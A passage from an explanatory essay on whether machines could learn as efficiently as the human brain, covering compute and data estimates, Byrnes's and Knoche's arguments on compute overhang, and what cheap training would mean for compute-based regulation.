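Savings in data may also use up savings in compute. The qlabs contestants cut the text they needed tenfold by using at least 400 times as much compute. If each further tenfold cut had the same price, a 100,000-fold cut would multiply compute by

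400^5 = 1e13.

Nobody expects to use that much compute, and better methods would probably reduce the amount needed. But it shows that ensembles and repeated passes can't close both gaps.

Learning from less data can require a larger finished model. According to the LessWrong essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a version of EfficientZero V2 large enough to learn to drive from two years of experience would need more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current computer. Distillation can reduce the size of the finished model. Kim and colleagues trained a single model on the outputs of an ensemble eight times its size, and it kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's advantage.

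### Who will do the research?

The pace also depends on how much effort goes into research. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses an estimate from computer vision that training efficiency doubles 1.4 times each time cumulative research effort doubles. A 500-fold gain is about nine doublings of efficiency, so cumulative effort would have to double 6.4 times, to about 85 times its present total. Companies can't sustain the hiring this requires for very long.

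AI systems might supply the research effort instead. Forethought considers a company that can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Its median guess is that software would then improve eight times faster than it did between 2020 and 2024. If the speed-up lasted, a gap that takes 5.7 years to close at the threefold rate would close in about eight and a half months. That depends on whether AI adds researchers faster than improvements get harder to find. Forethought sees about a 60 per cent chance that progress would accelerate further, at least at first, but says it doesn't put much faith in the specific numbers.

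Recent tests suggest that AI agents cannot yet replace human researchers. METR (2026) studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of error in as little time as possible. It estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement takes very roughly $2,500 of human labour. After more than $10,000 of preliminary runs, it estimated that people become better value than agents above a budget of between $0 and $3,000, so agents were worth using for about the first 1 per cent of improvement at most. The contest covers only one kind of research, and METR finished this work in July 2026, before the latest models came out.

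Inefficient learning could itself slow the research meant to fix it. The 2026 Forethought article points out that today's models understand the transformer because they have read millions of posts and programs about it. When AI systems invent something new, there will be no such writing about it. A person could learn the new method from a few papers, but a model that learns inefficiently will need a large set of examples, which AI systems would have to write. The article's author also expects data to become harder to improve once it is better than anything human experts can produce, but would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the time that AI systems take to transform their own software.

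### Is the brain a limit?

So far we have treated the brain's lifetime compute as the end point of the trend. But machines could eventually learn with less compute than that, or they could always need more.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) use a lifetime of human learning as a yardstick for how much better software could get. They call their paper, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a rough note.

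1. They take human learning to use 1e24 FLOP.
2. They assume that GPT-6 will take 1e29 FLOP to train and that each of its operations will be as useful as one of the brain's. Matching the brain's efficiency would then be an improvement of five orders of magnitude.
3. They add 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for improvements on the brain itself, which makes 9 to 17 in all, with a midpoint of 13.

The initial estimate of five orders of magnitude already looks too high. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, but its training compute hasn't been published, and the largest known run is still Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP. If GPT-6 took 1e27 FLOP, it used only three orders of magnitude more compute than a human brain uses in a lifetime.

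For the improvements on the brain, Forethought's 2025 paper gives a list.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Learn from far more data than a person gets in a lifetime | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Study only relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Use better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Drop the brain's physical constraints, such as slow signals | 3 to 100 times |
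| Combine the traits that make some people cleverer than others | 3 to 10 times |
| Use a better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
| Let copies share their internal signals instead of talking | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying these gains gives 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Forethought lowered the upper end to 10, partly because it may have counted some gains twice. It acknowledges that most of the entries are guesses. The method would also have allowed a much larger or smaller number.

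The largest entry comes from applying the Chinchilla law to the brain. A brain has about 1e14 synapses and, by Forethought's count, gets about 1e9 data points in thirty years, or one per second. The law's optimum is about 20 data points per parameter, or 2e15 for a network with as many parameters as the brain has synapses. By its formula, a smaller network trained on much more data could do as well with about 4.5 orders of magnitude less compute. But this extrapolates the law far beyond the data it was fitted to. Without this entry, the list gives 3 to 9 orders of magnitude.

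Even if the entry is right, a machine would use fewer operations than the brain by reading far more than any person could, which would make it less sample efficient. The easiest way to beat the brain on operations may therefore move machines further from human sample efficiency.

Forethought's limits also apply to how much more capable a model could become with the same compute, whereas our extrapolation is about how little compute could produce the same capability. Forethought thinks there may be much less room for progress of the second kind. For instance, nobody could train a machine of human ability with the compute that GPT-4 uses to produce one token. The biggest fall in compute that the paper found in Epoch AI's data was a hundredfold, over three years, for models at GPT-2's level. Closing a gap of 500 would take a fall five times as large.

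In an online discussion of Cotra's report, Rohin Shah predicted that neural networks would not reach human sample efficiency. He trusted the scaling laws, which showed that large networks need a lot of data. He also thought evolution could build in prior knowledge that engineers would find harder to supply, so machines would need extra data to compensate.

Scaling laws describe only the methods they were fitted to, so they can't be used to predict how much data a new method would need. But Shah's prediction has held up well for language models, since ordinary changes to training methods have saved so little data. The argument about priors is harder to judge. EMPA learned simple games at human speed once its designers gave it the right concepts, but nobody has written down the concepts a child starts with.

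Shah's prediction concerns samples, while Davidson and his co-authors were estimating operations, so both could be right.

There must also be a minimum number of samples that people and machines alike need in order to learn something. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* argues that there are probably mathematical limits on how fast anything can learn, and criticises people who imagine a superintelligence working out almost everything from almost no data. In EMPA's games, for example, even the cleverest player would need about 125 yes-or-no answers to identify the rules if every possible game were equally likely. A player who already knew that most of those games never occur would need fewer, so the limit depends on prior knowledge as well as on the learner. We don't know how close people are to this limit in ordinary life.

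Forethought's 2026 article predicts that AI will eventually match or exceed human sample efficiency, but only late in, or after, a period when AI systems rapidly improve their own software. Its author is unsure whether training from scratch will ever reach that level, a view close to Shah's, and has more hope for models that learn within a session, practise on examples they generate themselves, or use a method not yet invented.

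## What would follow if machines suddenly learned as efficiently as people?

On current trends, machines will take at least a few years to learn with as few operations as the brain, and probably decades to learn from as little data. A new learning method could close either gap much sooner. If it needed only as many operations as a brain, researchers could immediately run it on chips that companies had already bought for less efficient methods. This situation, in which far more compute is already available than a new method needs, is called a compute overhang.

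The idea is older than large language models. LessWrong's *Computing overhang* entry cites a 2012 chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. According to the entry, engineers can design an intelligent machine by a completely different process from the one that produced the brain, so the compute needed to emulate a full brain is a poor guide to how much they will need.

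### How large would the overhang be?

The largest AI clusters of 2025 had about 200,000 chips of the H100 class. Each can perform about 1e15 FLOP/s, but we can assume that a training run reaches only a third of that. The whole cluster then performs

200,000 × 1e15 FLOP/s ÷ 3 = 6.7e19 FLOP/s,

and gets through the 1e24 FLOP of a brain's lifetime in 15,000 seconds, or about four hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the price in Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, this would cost about $1.7 million.

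The table repeats the calculation for both ends of Carlsmith's range. It also gives the time for 1,000 H100s, and for one gaming card that performs 1e14 FLOP/s and always runs at full speed.

| Lifetime compute | 200,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s | One gaming card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e22 FLOP (low) | 2.5 minutes | 8 hours | 3 years |
| 1e24 FLOP (central) | 4 hours | 5 weeks | 300 years |
| 1e26 FLOP (high) | 17 days | 10 years | 30,000 years |

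Four hours of training would produce a machine that had learned about as much as one adult, which is far less than a language model knows. But the same cluster could then run 67,000 copies of it at the speed of a brain, and each copy could study something different. In a year, the cluster could also work through about 2,000 lifetimes of learning. Nobody knows how much more capable than one person a machine would become if it could combine all that learning.

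### From ten million dollars to one gaming card

Byrnes has argued for a large overhang in several posts, and his estimates of the compute have fallen over time. He called his 2021 figure of less than $10 million plausible, meaning more than 25 per cent likely. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* he also guessed that engineers would take three to six years to build good software and chips for the new method. Deep learning took about seven years to get from AlexNet in 2012 to GPT-2 in 2019, but he expected the new method to take less time because much of what engineers built in those years would still be useful.

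In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes adjusted Carlsmith's calculation to estimate what a finished machine would need to run.

1. Byrnes lowered the top of Carlsmith's range for spikes from 1e15 a second to 1e14, because he thought the brain was much more likely to have 1e14 synapses than 1e15, and that a typical synapse receives a spike only once every ten seconds.
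2. He allowed 1 FLOP for each spike, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, partly because a model of cortical neurons suggests that their synapses mostly perform simple logical operations. This gives at most 1e14 FLOP/s.
3. As in 2021, he expected a program that runs the brain's method directly to need much less compute than a simulation of the neurons. This time he guessed a factor of about 100 and wrote that he was "stating this without justification".

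He therefore considered 1e14 FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound. An Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, reaches 8.3e13 FLOP/s. He gave a 75 per cent chance that one gaming computer with this card could run, at human speed, an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann.

Byrnes later added an example that supports the third step. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who tried to imitate it perfectly struggled to make his program keep up on a 3-gigahertz computer, while less exact imitations had run well on 25-megahertz computers in the 1990s. The perfect imitation needed about 120 times the clock speed of the less exact ones, close to Byrnes's factor of 100. But the programmers behind the less exact imitations could study a finished design, and nobody has one for the brain.

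In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes extended the claim from running the machine to training it. He guessed that a machine with human abilities and human speed would need "something like one consumer gaming GPU" even to learn everything from scratch. (A GPU is a graphics processor, the kind of chip that also trains AI models.)

Raising a newborn into a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain compute as that engineer uses in a year of work. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, estimated that for AI the same ratio could be several hundred million. If Byrnes is right that the ratio for a brain-like machine would be closer to 20, anyone who could run such a machine for 20 years could also train one.

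### Checking the claim about one card

At 1e14 FLOP/s, a single card would need about 300 years to perform 1e24 FLOP. Byrnes's upper bound for the brain's rate reduces the lifetime total to 1e23, which would still take an RTX 4090 about 38 years. If we also accept his unjustified factor of 100, the total becomes

1e12 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e21 FLOP,

and the card could finish in about 140 days. So the claim depends mostly on the step for which Byrnes gives the least evidence. A shorter childhood helps only a little. He pointed out in 2021 that the smartest 15-year-olds program better than most adults, but training for 15 years instead of 30 only halves the compute.

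Another figure in *Foom & Doom 1* is easier to defend. Byrnes expects training to take a thousandth of the compute that developers used on language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2e25 FLOP, and a thousandth of that is 2e22 FLOP, or 2e13 FLOP/s over a billion seconds, which is near the low end of Carlsmith's range. One RTX 4090 would need over seven years. Ten H100s would need 23 days at full speed. At a third of full speed, they would need ten weeks and cost about $33,000.

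Byrnes acknowledges in a footnote that one card might take "many months", and says he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s. The gaming card is best understood as an illustration of how little compute he has in mind.

These times may also be too short because a graphics card reaches its advertised speed only when it multiplies large, dense tables of numbers. Most synapses are silent at any moment, and a program that skips the silent ones can't use the card as efficiently. A commenter on the 2023 post raised this objection. A program that implements the brain's method in some other way might avoid the problem, but we can't know until somebody finds the method.

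### Does the brain fit in memory?

A computer must store a model's parameters as well as compute with them. Storing the brain's 1e14 synapses at one byte each would take 100 terabytes, more than 6,000 times the 16 gigabytes of memory that Byrnes assumed for his gaming computer.

Byrnes replied that synapses hold very little learned information. He estimated the total at about 10 gigabytes, or a thousandth of a bit per synapse, reasoning that even this much would require permanently storing 100 bits every second for 25 years. An RTX 4090 can read about 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could read all of this information 100 times a second. He suggested that the brain has so many synapses because each one also does computation, and the same fact may be needed for many calculations in different places.

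Byrnes made two corrections in June 2024. He raised his limit for an adult's memory to 100 gigabytes, because Kim Peek reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word, and those alone might take up 3 gigabytes. He also concluded that a learner needs much more storage than the information it ends up with, because it has to keep track of a huge number of possible explanations until the evidence favours one. He compared this to developers who get better results by training a large model and then compressing it than by training a small one from the start.

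Byrnes stood by his headline estimates, but these corrections weaken the later claim about training. A trained machine might fit on one card even if a machine that is still learning does not. Jacob Cannell, another writer on LessWrong, thought that training would take about 1,000 GPUs because of memory rather than compute. A commenter on the 2023 post assumed 68 terabytes of memory for the brain and calculated that this would take 960 chips, which would have cost about $24 million.

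Even if Cannell is right, a large overhang would remain. On the central estimate, a thousand H100s could do as much computation in five weeks as a brain does in a lifetime, and companies already own hundreds of thousands of these chips.

### Would learning from less data take more compute?

Samuel Knoche's LessWrong essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* gives the most detailed reply to Byrnes. Knoche expects most further savings in data to require extra compute. He concludes that training a machine with human abilities will probably take at least 1,000 times the compute that the best consumer GPU can provide.

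Knoche also doubts that running the brain's learning rule on a computer would be an improvement. Researchers have proposed several rules that neurons could plausibly follow, but these suit slow, noisy cells that can communicate only with their neighbours, and GPUs have none of these limits. Many of the rules require running the network several times before each adjustment, need extra networks to help with learning, or work less well as networks grow.

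Byrnes replied in the comments that sample efficiency isn't his main reason for expecting training to need little compute. He starts from how much computation the brain seems to do. This is a good reply, because the brain's 1e24 FLOP already includes its replay, planning and imagination. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, people show that a learner can learn from few words with about that much compute. Knoche's evidence is about methods engineers already know, and it gives good reason to expect those methods to need more compute.

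Knoche's and Byrnes's estimates of total compute are also closer than they seem. A gaming card running for a year performs about 2.6e21 FLOP, and a thousand times that is the compute of two or three brain lifetimes. So a machine could meet Knoche's minimum and still learn with roughly as much compute as a person uses, which would be a large overhang for anyone who owned a big cluster.

Some methods might save both data and compute. A learner that chooses what to find out next can sometimes learn far more from each example. For instance, someone can identify a number between one and a million with 20 yes-or-no questions if each question halves the remaining possibilities, but would usually need many more with randomly chosen questions. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, considers whether this could explain the entire human advantage, but notes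 that the things children choose to look at don't seem especially informative.

### Can many lives run at once?

A cluster can finish a lifetime of computation in four hours only if thousands of chips can work at the same time. If a machine had to learn one thing after another, as a person does, additional chips would speed it up very little.

In 2021, Byrnes used AlphaStar to estimate how quickly such a machine could be trained. AlphaStar took 14 days to train with about 1e23 FLOP, so if engineers could divide the work equally well, they could perform 1e24 FLOP in 140 days, simulating about 80 seconds of life for every second of real time. Older measurements suggested that supercomputers could barely simulate a brain in real time, because their chips would spend so long sending signals to one another. Byrnes replied that most of the brain's connections are short, so a single chip could handle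 both ends. He estimated that only about a thousandth as many signals would have to pass between chips.

*Foom & Doom 1* estimates that training would take a couple of weeks. It assumes a speed-up of at least a hundredfold from faster chips, parallel learning, and cutting out the time people spend on things other than learning. A hundredfold speed-up would reduce 20 years to about ten weeks, so finishing in two weeks would require a speed-up of about 500-fold.

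Parallel learning would mean running many copies of the machine on different experiences and merging the changes to their parameters. Language models are already trained this way, with each update combining what the model learned from many passages. It may work less well for a learner that resembles a child. Frank found that children learn more from the words they hear when they already know more language. If that is true of learning in general, a thousand copies with eleven days of experience each would learn less in total than one copy with thirty years of experience.

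Chips also can't speed up real-world experience. Byrnes thinks a machine could learn nearly everything from videos, books and virtual environments, with a little practice on real objects at the end. He may be right about general abilities, but a machine would still have to learn a particular office's procedures while working there.

### Would the first version be clumsy?

Byrnes expects the change to be abrupt. He thinks that once a new method does anything that looks like general intelligence, researchers will need only 0 to 30 more person-years of work, over no more than two years, to build a machine that outperforms people at almost everything. He compares this to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled player and then very little more to surpass everyone. He also thinks neuroscience could help researchers who got stuck, since about 100,000 papers describe in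 detail how the brain works.

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argued that the change would be slower. The first machines to use a new method would be inefficient and might need 1,000 times as much compute as a person uses in a lifetime. Researchers would combine them with language models and run them on the largest clusters. On this view, somebody would automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superhuman machine on a gaming card.

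The commenter also disputed the comparison with AlphaZero. Machines took many years to get from moderate to superhuman play in chess and Go. The commenter estimated that, even with AlphaZero's method, going from a skilled human's level to one far beyond the best player takes 30 to 300 times more compute.

If the first version needed a thousand lifetimes of compute, or 1e27 FLOP, the 200,000-chip cluster could train it in about six months. So the richest companies could train even a very inefficient version, and the overhang would appear as researchers made it more efficient.

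Byrnes argues that anyone who expects a slow change must identify a bottleneck that lets a method do impressive things but keeps it from surpassing people even after hundreds of person-years of work. The commenter suggests that compute efficiency is that bottleneck. The history of the transformer supports this answer, since its advantage over the LSTM became large only as developers spent years building bigger models. A method that needs little compute might not follow this pattern, because researchers could run it at full scale in the first month.

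### Why has nobody found it?

Cotra argues that some company would already have trained such a machine. Byrnes associates Paul Christiano with a broader version of this argument, that profitable technologies rarely appear in sudden jumps. Many people are looking for improvements, so somebody usually finds a poor version first, and others improve it gradually.

Byrnes accepts that sudden jumps are rare but gives a few examples of simple ideas that people could have had much earlier, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. Statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others offered a simple framework. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, remains unsolved despite a million-dollar prize, but Byrnes doesn't think this proves that its solution must be complicated.

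The suitcase is a poor comparison, because no one spent billions of dollars looking for a way to make luggage easier to move. The strongest evidence for Byrnes's position is that the brain exists and neuroscientists can't explain how it learns. This shows there is something to find, but not that the answer is simple enough for a small team to find or that it will run efficiently on a GPU. Byrnes says nobody knows when someone will find it, and usually guesses 5 to 25 years.

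### Who is looking for it?

Several well-known researchers, including Sutskever at Safe Superintelligence and LeCun, want machines to learn more like people do. Byrnes points to a wider group of researchers who test new methods on small models and publish their results. He thinks progress depends mostly on this group, and he hopes they fail until somebody knows how to make such a machine safe. He complains that they use words such as "controllability" and "robustness", which make their work sound like safety research.

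None of the public results described so far combines human sample efficiency with low compute use across many kinds of task. GPT-6 Astra did well on ARC-AGI-3 only after learning from an enormous corpus, and the NanoGPT Slowrun entries reduced the text they needed by using far more compute. These results fit Knoche's view better than Byrnes's, though they are weak evidence about a method that nobody has invented.

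### What it would mean for limits on compute

Some governments and researchers want to control advanced AI by regulating compute, because large clusters are expensive and easy to find. Rules might require developers to report training runs above a certain size or limit who can buy chips. These rules would work less well if a capable machine needed less compute.

| Compute to train a machine that learns like a person | Who could do it | Effect of limits on compute |
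|---|---|---|
| 1e27 FLOP or more | A few companies and governments | Limits would work about as well as they do now |
| About 1e24 FLOP | Anyone with 1,000 H100s for five weeks | Limits would have to cover much smaller runs |
| 1e22 FLOP or less | Tens of thousands of groups | Limits would do little |

A new method that needed less data but more compute would leave the largest developers in control. It could even strengthen their position, because rivals with good data but few chips would gain less from it. Knoche expects something like this and thinks limits on training compute are unlikely to become irrelevant.

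On the central estimate for the brain, a machine that learned as efficiently as a person would need 1e24 FLOP of training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 1e25 FLOP, so this machine would fall below the threshold. Regulators could lower the threshold tenfold, but they would then have to supervise many models that learned inefficiently and posed little danger. A rule based on what a model can do would avoid this, though Byrnes points out that tests might miss abilities that a machine learns after they end.

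If Byrnes is right that training would take 2e22 FLOP, governments could hardly control it. In *Foom & Doom 1* he estimates that tens of thousands of people or groups around the world could train such a machine, and says that knowing the location of every large data centre would help only slightly. Governments would have to control the algorithm, and he doubts that they can. The United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, but it spread anyway and courts struck the restrictions down.

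Limits on running compute are weaker in every case, since a finished model can be much smaller than the system that trained it. Knoche thinks a model with human abilities might run on a consumer GPU even if its training took a large cluster, but he doubts it could improve itself much further there. Byrnes thinks the parameters of such a model would eventually leak, and that people could then adapt it with far less compute than it took to train. He therefore doubts that the amount of compute used in the original training matters much to policy.

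The possibility of an overhang also affects whether a limit on compute is useful. If a government caps the size of training runs but chip factories keep working, the stock of chips grows, and more compute would be available to run a new method when it arrived. Limiting the number of chips would instead reduce the overhang. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that developing advanced AI sooner would be safer, partly because less unused compute would have accumulated. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* replies that if one gaming computer is enough for such an AI, the world already has vastly more compute than it needs, so hurrying wouldn't remove the overhang.

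Large developers would still have an advantage, because the same method would produce more capable machines on a large cluster than on a small one. Some people hope that responsible companies would use their more capable machines to protect everyone from careless users. Byrnes thinks a single small group could do enormous harm, for example by designing a pandemic, however capable the large companies' machines were. He compares this to research that makes viruses more dangerous, which capable people and powerful institutions have so far failed to ban.
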